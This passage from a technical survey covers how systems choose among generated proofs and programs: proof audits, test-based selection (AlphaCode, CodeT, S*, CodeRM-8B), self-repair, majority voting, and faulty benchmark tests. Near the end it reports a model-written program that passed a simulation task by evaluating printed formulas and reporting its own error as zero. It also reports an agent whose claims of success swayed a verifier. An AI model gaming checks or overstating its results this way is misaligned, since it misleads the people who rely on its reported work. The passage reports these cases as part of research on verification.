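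Stricter checks can also reject good proofs. When a user reran DeepSeek's MiniF2F solutions in a newer version of Lean, 73 failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems they used. An audit should therefore use the version the model wrote the proof for. Checking one of the valid proofs took almost 18 gigabytes of memory, more than some laptops have.

Even a careful audit leaves two risks. The kernel could contain a bug, which is why Trail of Bits recommends developing independent kernels that can check the same proofs. The trusted copy of the statement could also be wrong, as it was for two of the 49 PutnamBench proofs that passed SafeVerify.

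The timing of the audit also matters. If a system stops at the first proof that passes a basic check and audits it only afterwards, an invalid proof can make it miss a theorem that it would have proved a few attempts later. If the system audits the proof before deciding whether to stop, an invalid proof uses up only one attempt. This adds little work, since only proofs that pass the basic check need auditing, and in a tree search it also keeps invalid proofs from being rewarded.

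## Choosing programs by running tests

Passing unit tests is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof that Lean accepts, and its strength depends on who wrote the tests. Tests that come with a problem are usually right, but many problems come with few or none. A model can write more, but some will be wrong, and the system has to judge programs without knowing which tests are right.

### Filtering and grouping

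DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, could generate any number of programs for a problem but submit only ten. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), it first discarded the programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99 per cent of them but could still leave thousands. A second model then generated new inputs, without expected outputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

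Suppose the task is to square a number, the only example test is that 2 should give 4, and a model has written four programs: n × n, n², n + n and n + 1. The test removes n + 1, which returns 3, but the other three return 4. On the new input 3, the first two return 9 and n + n returns 6. Choosing from the larger group therefore gives a correct program, even if the right answer for 3 isn't provided.

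Grouping is a majority vote on what programs do instead of on their text, so it needs the correct candidates to agree and the wrong ones to differ. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried grouping without example tests on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Grouping raised the success rate of InCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 21.3 to 26.7 per cent, but lowered that of a 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model from 42.4 to 41.0 per cent.

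New test inputs can also be generated without a model. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) uses fuzzing, which repeatedly alters inputs to reach parts of a program that earlier inputs missed. The system needs no example tests and chooses a program without further model calls, which would suit a small model on a laptop. Ouyang and Chen report that it matches or beats other methods while using a fraction of the time and tokens.

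### Tests the model writes itself

In CodeT, the model that wrote the programs also writes tests, including the expected outputs. It is given the description of the function again, followed by the start of a test, and fills in the rest. It has no correct program to run, so it has to predict each output, and some predictions are wrong.

One wrong test can make the system discard a correct program. Suppose the task is to square a number n, and the model writes a test in which squaring 1 gives 2. If the system discards every program that fails a test, it discards the correct programs and keeps the incorrect program n + n. Chen and colleagues call a test toxic if the correct solution fails it but at least one generated program passes it.

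CodeT therefore runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, without requiring any program to pass them all. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT submits a program from the group with the highest score. The table shows the scores for three of the squaring programs on five tests, two of which are wrong. The scores of 6 and 4 match those in Chen and colleagues' example.

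| Program | 0 → 0 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 9 | 1 → 2 (wrong) | 5 → 10 (wrong) | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n × n | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| n² | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| n + n | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The doubling program passes the most tests, so counting passed tests alone would select it. The correct programs win because there are two of them. If the model had also written 2 × n, a second doubling program, the wrong group would have scored 8 and won.

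Choosing the highest-scoring group of programs sometimes selects correct programs and sometimes incorrect ones. On one HumanEval problem, which asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold, 30 programs got the boundary case wrong and passed 226 tests. The 61 correct programs passed only 218 tests, but their score was almost twice as high. Another problem asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the sum of the "first index value, last index value" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Four programs incorrectly added up the whole list, and they were chosen over the three that added only the first and last values, as intended.

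Test quality matters a great deal for small models. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem from InCoder and CodeGen, then chose among them once with tests from the model that wrote the programs and once with tests from code-davinci-002, a stronger OpenAI model.

| Model and benchmark | Single attempt | Own tests | Stronger model's tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder 6.7B, HumanEval | 16.4% | 20.6% | 26.8% | 47.5% |
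| InCoder 6.7B, MBPP | 21.3% | 34.4% | 50.3% | 66.2% |
| CodeGen 16B, HumanEval | 29.7% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| CodeGen 16B, MBPP | 42.4% | 49.5% | 60.0% | 79.1% |

When InCoder's own tests are used to choose among its programs on MBPP, its success rate is 31.8 points below its coverage. Using the stronger model's tests halves that gap. InCoder had already written the correct programs, but its tests were not good enough to identify them. These models date from 2022, and current small models write better tests but also attempt harder problems.

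Some later systems try to remove or fix bad tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's agreement rule to discard tests that look invalid. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the model revise its tests as well as its code after a failure. This can stop a wrong test from blocking a correct program, but the model could also change a correct test to fit a wrong program.

### Writing more tests

If the mistakes in generated tests are partly random, more tests should help cancel them out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* by choosing the program that passed the most of up to 100 generated tests. Adding more tests written by GPT-4o raised Llama3-8B's success rate by about 11 points and Llama3-70B's by about 5 on HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more thorough hidden tests. Among problems for which the model had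 written at least one correct program, the benefit was larger on the harder ones.

Ma and colleagues then trained CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes tests, on tests written by Llama3.1-70B. They kept only tests that a known correct solution passed, and removed those that failed to reject a weaker model's wrong programs. When CodeRM-8B's tests were used to choose among 100 programs by Llama3-8B for each problem, the success rate rose from 53.6 to 72.0 per cent on HumanEval Plus and from 49.2 to 66.7 per cent on MBPP Plus. With tests by Llama3.1-70B, the rates were 72.0 and 65.3 per cent, so on these benchmarks CodeRM-8B was as useful as a test writer almost nine times its size.

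LiveCodeBench collects new contest problems over time, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. On 168 of its problems, Llama3-8B improved only from 12.0 to 15.2 per cent with CodeRM-8B's tests, a gain of about five problems.

The tests' error rates may be one reason. On HumanEval Plus, a single CodeRM-8B test accepts 61 per cent of correct programs and 11 per cent of wrong ones. A vote of 100 tests accepts 77 per cent of correct programs but also 16 per cent of wrong ones, so the ratio of true to false acceptance falls from 5.5 to 4.7. These ratios give a precision ceiling of about 10 per cent with one test and 9 per cent with 100 for a model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. For a model that is right half the time, the ceilings are 85 and 82 per cent.

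This is only a rough guide, because Ma and colleagues rank programs by the number of tests they pass, and average error rates hide differences between problems. The gain on LiveCodeBench could also be small because Llama3-8B wrote few correct programs there. Still, error rates like these show why a hundred generated tests can work well on easy problems but fail to pick out a rare solution to a hard one.

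### Inputs that tell two programs apart

Many tests cannot help choose between two programs because both give the same output. In the squaring example, the inputs 0 and 2 don't help because doubling and squaring them give the same result. S*, a system by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), looks for inputs such as 3, for which the candidates give different outputs.

S* writes 16 programs and runs each on the tests given with the problem. The model can then debug a failed program up to twice, using the outputs and error messages. S* groups the resulting programs by their outputs on generated inputs and compares the groups in pairs. For each pair, a language model reads one program from each group and writes inputs on which their outputs should differ. S* runs both programs on these inputs, and the model uses the results to choose the better program. S* takes its answer from the group that wins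 the most comparisons. The model has two outputs to compare, so it doesn't have to work out the correct one by itself, but it can still choose the wrong program.

Li and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. In the table, the vote groups 16 programs by their outputs and picks one from the largest group. Debugging revises a single program up to twice using the given tests.

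| Parameters | Single attempt | Vote | Debugging | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 7.0% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 18.4% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 42.7% |
| 7 billion | 29.4% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 54.4% |
| 14 billion | 44.8% | 50.8% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| 32 billion | 47.4% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 70.1% |

The smallest model improves ninefold, and the 7-billion-parameter model with S* beats a single attempt by the 32-billion-parameter one. S* generates sixteen programs and revises each up to twice, which makes up to 48 programs in total. If the programs are equally long, generating 48 of them with the 7-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much computation as one attempt by the larger model, and the selection stage adds more.

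The separating inputs are probably not the main reason for S*'s large lead over the vote, because S* also uses the given tests and debugging, and the vote, as Li and colleagues describe it, uses neither. Li and colleagues compared selection methods separately on a smaller set of recent problems, with eight programs per problem, and every method first applied the given tests.

| How the system chooses after the given tests | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | QwQ-32B |
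|---|---|---|---|
| At random among the programs that pass | 42.3% | 54.6% | 64.3% |
| Most generated tests passed | 42.3% | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 42.3% | 55.5% | 68.6% |
| Separating inputs | 44.5% | 58.3% | 69.7% |

After programs had been selected with the given tests, selecting further with generated tests added nothing to the score of the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.2 points to that of the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. Li and colleagues' conclusion that generated tests give no improvement seems to rest on an arithmetic error. Their table gives an average of 53.1 per cent for generated tests over four models, below the 53.8 per cent for given tests alone, but the four scores average 55.3 per cent.

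Choosing programs with separating inputs worked best for every model, though a lead of 2.2 points from a single run may be partly chance. GPT-4o mini wrote both the generated tests and the separating inputs, so the comparison does not show that a 7-billion-parameter model could write useful inputs for itself.

Self-written tests seem to help more when there are no given tests than when they are added to given ones. InCoder gained 13.1 points on MBPP from its own tests, without any given tests. The models and benchmarks differ, but a plausible explanation is that given tests remove the programs with obvious faults, and the remaining programs tend to fail on unusual inputs, for which a model is also more likely to predict the wrong output.

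On CodeContests, a harder benchmark with an average of two given tests and about 200 hidden ones per problem, S* was limited both by whether the model wrote a correct program and by whether the system selected it. With S*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 10.9 per cent of 165 problems, and a perfect choice among its programs would have solved 12.1 per cent. The difference is two problems, so in almost all its failures the model never wrote a correct program. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 21.8 per cent and could have solved 29.7 per cent. It wrote correct programs for many more problems, but S* failed to select a correct one for a larger share of them.

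### Repair from error messages

Failed tests can also guide the next attempt. In self-repair, the model revises its failed program using an error message or an input that produced the wrong output. As with Lean proofs, a fair comparison sets self-repair against the same number of fresh attempts.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with generating fresh ones, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama. On HumanEval, repair solved up to 10 per cent more problems than Code Llama's fresh programs did. On APPS, a harder set of programming problems, repair by Code Llama mostly solved as many problems as fresh programs did, or fewer.

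The split between new programs and repairs also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS problem and repaired each once, it did 5 per cent better than when it wrote 20 new programs. When it wrote two and tried ten repairs of each, it did 3 per cent worse than with 22 new programs. A larger first set is more likely to include a program that is nearly right.

To find out why repair failed, Olausson and colleagues had one model explain the fault and another rewrite the program. When a stronger model explained the faults in Code Llama's programs, Code Llama did better at every budget than with its own explanations or with fresh sampling. It could often correct a fault once it had an accurate explanation. GPT-4 was also limited by poor diagnosis, though less so. Its repairs succeeded 33 per cent of the time with its own explanations and 53 per cent with those of human programmers. On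 a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were inaccurate, compared with seven of the programmers' 80.

More recent evidence suggests that the smallest models may gain nothing from the error message. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP Plus under four conditions, each with the same number of retries. In the first, the model tried again without seeing its failed program. In the others, it saw that program along with a bare notice that it had failed (a placebo), the real test output, or the test output and a written reflection on it.

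Retrying blindly was best for the two smaller models and statistically tied with the best condition for the largest, and it used 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens. Real test output gave no measurable advantage over the placebo. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, seeing the failed program lowered the success rate by 6.1 points. Verma attributes this to anchoring. After seeing their failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they started afresh. Seeing the failed program also lowered the success rate in a second model family.

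*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that recent models of 8 billion parameters benefit from repair without special training. This does not necessarily conflict with Verma's result, because repair can beat a single attempt and still do no better than a fresh second attempt. The S* results do not settle whether repair beats a fresh attempt either. Debugging raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.4 to 39.9 per cent, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with three fresh programs filtered by the same tests. They also found that the benefit usually levelled off after two or three rounds, and that adding generated tests to the given ones during debugging brought no consistent gain.

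Training may make small models better at repairing code, as it did for repairing Lean proofs. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* cites earlier systems that trained models of 350 million to 13 billion parameters to repair their own code. It also cites a study in which an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little or lost accuracy when it debugged against its own tests. If a very small model hasn't had such training, its user has good reason to choose between programs by their test results and use the remaining attempts to generate new ones.

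### Fixing bugs in real software

Existing software usually comes with regression tests, which check that features that used to work still do. These tests rarely cover a newly reported bug, so a model has to write a test that reproduces it. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a verifier that runs no code, using the 500 or so bug reports of SWE-Bench Verified. Its 32-billion-parameter agent, whose attempts *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* later reanalysed, fixed 34.4 per cent of the bugs in one attempt. With 26 attempts per bug, it fixed 64.4 per cent at least once.

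The test-based verifier is a second 32-billion-parameter model that explores the software and writes tests for the bug, ten at a time. The system discards the fixes that do worst on the regression tests and ranks the rest by the number of new tests they pass. The test-free verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the bug report, the agent's record of its work and the final fix, and estimates the probability that the fix is correct.

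With 26 attempts, the test-based verifier alone reached 43.7 per cent and the test-free one alone reached 42.8, and both levelled off quickly. They had different weaknesses. For most bugs, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct fixes from the best-ranked wrong ones, so many candidates tied. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct fix. Toxic tests were rare, but for some bugs they made up as much as a tenth of the total.

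The test-free verifier can separate candidates that pass the same tests, but it relies heavily on the agent's account of its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that was given only the final fix, the success rate fell to 37.6 per cent. In one case, the verifier accepted a wrong fix while giving most attention to passages where the agent wrote that the fix worked.

The combined verifier first keeps only the fixes that the test-free model rates highest. It runs the regression tests on these, counts how many generated tests each one passes, and adds the test-free score. Because that score lies between 0 and 1, it mainly breaks ties between fixes that pass the same number of tests. The combined verifier raised the agent's success rate to 51.0 per cent, recovering 16.6 of the 30 percentage points between its single-attempt success rate and its coverage, compared with 9.3 for the test-based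 verifier alone.

The combined system reached 42.9 per cent without any tests, 47.4 per cent with the regression tests it was given, and 51.0 per cent when tests it wrote itself were added. The agent and the candidates were the same in all three cases, so the regression tests contributed 4.5 points and the self-written tests another 3.6. With tests from an earlier system, whose model wrote them without exploring the software, the total was 48.8 per cent.

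Generating more tests was also a better use of extra computation than generating more fixes. Adding five attempted fixes to the original 16 raised the success rate from 47.6 to 48.4 per cent. Adding five runs of the test writer instead raised it to 49.3 per cent, and those runs usually take less computation. For test-free verifiers, *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that developers should also measure how accurately a verifier classifies individual fixes and how well its scores match the true probability of success.

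Together, the weights of the three R2E-Gym models take up 156 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Jain and colleagues also trained smaller agents with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which fixed 19.0 and 26.8 per cent of the bugs in one attempt, respectively. They tested selection only with the largest agent. Because a smaller agent produces more wrong fixes for each correct one, verifiers with the same error rates would probably recover less of its coverage.

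## Wrong programs that pass their tests

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote this program for it:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The program picks the right numbers but cuts off their decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It passes HumanEval's tests because they use only whole numbers. A search that stops at the first passing program would submit it, even if the next attempt would have been correct.

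### Original tests as the verifier, stricter tests as the truth

To count wrong programs that pass their tests, researchers need a second, stricter set of tests that the search never uses. EvalPlus provides such tests in HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to accept or reject each program, then counted an accepted program as correct only if it also passed the EvalPlus tests. If they had used the original tests for both steps, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

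Each model generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. The models ranged from Vicuna 7B and Code Llama 7B to GPT-4o. On both benchmarks, the lower a model's accuracy on a single attempt, the more of its passing programs were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear and held across model families.

For several weaker models, the precision ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt and no tests, so they could not match GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they made.

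The estimates are least certain for the weakest models, because precision can't be estimated on a problem where no program passes. Cohere's Command Light still had many such problems after 1,000 attempts at each.

Stroebl and colleagues also read ten wrong programs that had passed the original tests. Some contained logical errors. For example, a program written by Llama 3.1 8B was supposed to count certain pairs of numbers in a list but counted repeated pairs only once. Others mishandled unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or ran too slowly on the larger inputs in the extended tests.

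At least one of the examples that Stroebl and colleagues print is debatable. The task was to find all words of at least four characters in a text, and GPT-3.5's program split the text at the spaces. The extended test requires "long", but the program returns "long." with the full stop, and the task does not mention punctuation. They expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models about equally, but did not test this.

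When the prompt asked for a naming convention, short lines or comments, wrong programs that passed only the original tests also followed the instruction less often than correct programs did. Style might therefore help a little in choosing between passing programs, though the experiment did not try this.

### Two rates called "false positive"

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalysed the same programs and found an apparently opposite result. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31 per cent of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in step with single-attempt accuracy, and ten models on MBPP showed a similar pattern. Iyengar describes this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two papers measure different things.

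Researchers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Stroebl's group measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision, and Iyengar measured the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. The two can move in opposite directions, as the table shows for 1,000 programs from each of two hypothetical models. The solve rates of 10 and 90 per cent are invented, the false acceptance rates are the lowest and highest that Iyengar reported, and in this example every correct program passes.

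| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all passing | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| False acceptance rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 13.5 | 31 |
| Precision | 88% | 97% |

The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weaker model's. But its odds of writing a correct program are 81 times as high (9 to 1 rather than 1 to 9), so its passing programs are still more likely to be correct. A stronger model has higher precision whenever its odds of writing a correct program rise by a larger factor than its false acceptance rate.

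The weak model still cannot match the strong model, because it can score at most 88 per cent, while the strong model scores 90 per cent on its first attempt without any tests.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models do badly because they write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Iyengar's rates support a simpler explanation, that weaker models write far more wrong programs for every correct one, even though their wrong programs are much less likely to pass the tests than those of stronger models.

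Strong models' wrong programs probably pass tests more often because they are nearly right. A program that crashes fails any test, while one that mishandles a single rare input fails only if a test contains that input. Ambiguous tasks may add to the effect. If a model makes few real mistakes, a larger share of its "wrong" programs will be disputed cases, which are likely to pass the original tests.

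A false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the tests and the model. A developer who measures it with a small model and then switches to a stronger one will underestimate it unless they measure it again.

### When another attempt is worth making

So far a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. In practice it can be worse, because someone may deploy the faulty program. Suppose that a correct submission is worth 1, no submission is worth 0 and a wrong submission costs c. With solve rate p, true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f, one more attempt changes the expected payoff by

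$$tp - c\,f(1-p).$$

If computation is free, the attempt is worth making when this is positive, which is the same as

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)} > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The left side is the precision. It has to exceed 50 per cent if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, 80 per cent if it does four times as much, and 89 per cent if it does eight times as much. Rearranging gives a condition on the solve rate:

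$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c f}{t}.$$

If the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and c = 1, the model has to solve the problem in more than 20 per cent of attempts. A user does not know the solve rate of a new problem, but each rejection is evidence that it is low. A program that passes after many rejections is therefore more likely to be wrong.

The earlier model of easy and hard tasks, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, shows how quickly precision falls. The last column gives the highest cost at which the attempt is still worthwhile.

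| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Precision if the program passes | Worth making if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% | 0.62 |

At c = 2, the search should stop after one attempt, even if the tests reject it, and at c = 6 it should not start. Continuing indefinitely is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.6, because precision levels off at 37 per cent, the precision on the hard tasks.

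Long searches face the same difficulty even with much better tests. After 100 rejected attempts at a problem, the solve rate is probably below about 1 per cent. At c = 4 and a solve rate of 1 per cent, another attempt is worthwhile only if the tests accept fewer than about one in 400 wrong programs.

Repeated rejection also suggests that the problem's tests are strict, since lenient tests would probably have passed a wrong program by then. This partly offsets the evidence that the problem is hard. The fitted model omits this effect because it uses the same false acceptance rate for every task, so its stopping points may be too early.

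Stroebl and colleagues therefore also measured the payoff on real programs, where both effects are present. They took 200 programs per HumanEval problem, shuffled their order 1,000 times and calculated the average payoff for every limit up to 200 attempts. The share of wrong submissions still rose with the number of attempts. At c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. They report that the best limit is often below ten, even when computation is free, and that it drops to zero if the penalty for a wrong program is high enough.

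The result has an important exception for small models. With more attempts, the share of wrong submissions rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. The best number of attempts for these two families was much higher, especially when c was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They give no evidence of what c is in real use. It may be well above 1 for software where a bug can let in an attacker, and close to 0 when a programmer reviews every suggestion.

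### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject a correct program. Some are flaky, meaning they give different results when rerun on the same code. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of faults from open-source software, 11.3 per cent of problems have flaky tests, which occasionally reject even the official fix. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a fix that does not sort the items passes on some runs and fails on others.

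Search tends to increase the chance that such accidental passes are counted as successes. If a fix passes half the time and the model proposes it ten times, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing at least once. Rerunning the tests on an accepted program takes little compute and can expose the problem.

Other tests reject correct programs on every run. Of the 122 CodeContests test problems that come with Python solutions, 35 have solutions that are labelled correct but fail the tests. Some tests accept only one output where the problem allows several. Others use inputs that violate the problem description, such as a zero where it specifies a positive number, and correct programs may handle these inputs differently.

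Such tests distort measurements of coverage. A benchmark may reject a model's correct program and then, many attempts later, accept one that happens to produce the expected output. Part of the rise in coverage on CodeContests may therefore come from chance matches with the expected output, and the model may have solved some of the problems it appears to fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 difficult problems from the benchmark's 500. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

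In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix did not need. One problem involves making the tool pyreverse read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked features that the description did not ask for. In one of these problems, the description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three.

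OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent is not a rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the 500, and 362 were not audited. The faulty problems still matter for small models, because the 32-billion-parameter R2E-Gym agent failed all 26 attempts at about 36 per cent of the benchmark's problems, and some of those failures may be due to the tests rather than the agent's programs.

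They also bear on a question that Stroebl's group left open, whether a verifier ever rejects every correct solution to a problem. The `get_annotation` test comes close to doing so, because a model can pass it only by guessing the name or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not.

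In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks come from real software projects, which makes some of them too strict, too vague or misleading as problems for a model.

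Even developers who write their own checks make such mistakes. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which models restore old software or write engineering programs from a specification. They recorded 28 faults in their own checkers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. Four of the faults were numerical tolerances too strict for the methods the task prescribed.

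The two lenient faults were also serious. One gave full marks for passing at least 90 per cent of cases, so a circuit-design program could pass with 12 of 13 designs correct, even though a proof showed that the remaining design was wrong. The other let a 134-line program pass a fluid-simulation task without simulating anything. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported its own error as zero.

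The count of 24 to two does not show that over-strict tests are more common than lenient ones, because people tend to suspect a test when a capable model fails it and have less reason to inspect one that the model passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same bias, since it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

### What better tests can change

The ceiling that Stroebl's group found may reflect the tests they used, in which case stricter tests would raise it. For example, if the weak model in the earlier table had tests that accepted 0.15 per cent of its wrong programs instead of 1.5 per cent, the model's precision would rise from 88 to 98.7 per cent, well above the strong model's 90 per cent on a single attempt.

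Stroebl and colleagues report that their effect comes largely from problems with poor tests. Fewer than 90 per cent of passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems they analysed and 128 of the 321 from MBPP. The gap between weak and strong models widened when they restricted the analysis to these problems. The other problems, more than half of those analysed in each benchmark, had fairly reliable tests.

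EvalPlus shows that people can find many of the missing test cases. Its additional tests expose wrong programs that the original tests accept and can change how models rank, as Liu and colleagues note. In Stroebl's experiment, a program is correct if it passes the EvalPlus tests, so a search using those tests would by definition accept no wrong programs. Its true ceiling could still be below 100 per cent, because the extended tests may miss faults too.

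Better tests help less where the model rarely writes a correct program. In Iyengar's data on CodeContests, wrong programs rarely pass the public tests, and none of the models solves most of the problems, so stricter tests would make almost no difference.

The reply also holds only if someone can supply the tests. People wrote HumanEval's tests, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that people using a model on new problems will rarely have them. Model-written tests might widen the gap, since they can also reject correct programs, as CodeRM-8B's tests do.

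A stricter test suite usually rejects some correct programs, but a small model can often make up for this with more attempts. If the better tests in the example also rejected a fifth of the weak model's correct programs, its precision would fall only from 98.7 to 98.3 per cent, and the search would need about a quarter more attempts. A faulty test that rejects every correct program for a problem is more serious, because no number of attempts can succeed.

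Some problems in EvalPlus were faulty. Its developers removed 21 broken problems from the extended version of MBPP. Stroebl and colleagues excluded another 28 where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause of these failures was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers.

Agreement among failing programs can reveal faults in other tests too. Liu and colleagues recommend inspecting the checker when several independently written programs give the same answer and the reference gives another. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference because the reference included a scaling factor missing from the specification. But agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on an area but the reference value was right;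 the checker and the reference measured area in different ways.

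## Majority voting and shared errors

Many questions have a short answer but no test suite or proof checker to confirm it. For these, majority voting is the way to choose among answers that takes the least compute. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that it greatly improved performance on arithmetic and symbolic tasks. But voting only selects the answer the model gives most often, which can be wrong.

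### Where the vote settles

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a sample ends in answer y. As the number of samples N grows, the share of samples that give each answer approaches $p(y)$, so the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this with a standard bound on random sums. If the most likely answer leads a rival by a gap of δ, the chance that the rival has caught up after N samples is at most

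$$e^{-N\delta^2/2}.$$

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed.

With enough samples, a majority vote on a question almost always returns the model's most likely answer, unless two answers tie exactly. Accuracy over a whole benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most likely answer is correct. This is why Llama-3-8B-Instruct's majority-vote accuracy on MATH levelled off at around 100 samples while coverage kept rising.

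Suppose 30 per cent of a model's samples on a question are correct, 35 per cent give the same wrong answer, and the rest are spread over so many other answers that hardly any appear twice.

| Samples | Vote is correct | At least one sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 97% |
| 100 | 27% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 2% | almost 100% |

Taking ten votes helps on this question because the scattered answers rarely win, which leaves the correct answer nearly tied with one wrong answer. That wrong answer is slightly more common, so with enough votes it is almost certain to win. A developer who tested this question with ten samples would conclude that voting works and might pay for a thousand.

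A perfect verifier needs only one correct sample, whereas majority voting succeeds only if the correct answer is the most common. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that making samples more varied can raise coverage without improving the vote. The added variety can also make the vote worse if the correct answer is no longer the most common.

### Why Condorcet's jury theorem does not rescue the vote

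The usual argument for majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785. The theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a choice between two options. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100 per cent as the jury grows. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a jury of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

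Majority voting does not necessarily improve the accuracy of a language model that is right 60 per cent of the time on average. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right in 90 per cent of samples on three-fifths of the questions but in only 15 per cent of samples on the rest. With 101 votes per question, it gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so its accuracy is still about 60 per cent.

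The independence assumption fails. If one sample is correct, the question is probably one the model tends to answer correctly, so the chance that the next sample is also correct rises from 60 to 82.5 per cent. For a given question, the samples are independent because the model draws each one afresh. But they all come from the same model and share its tendency to make particular errors on that question, which drawing more samples does not correct.

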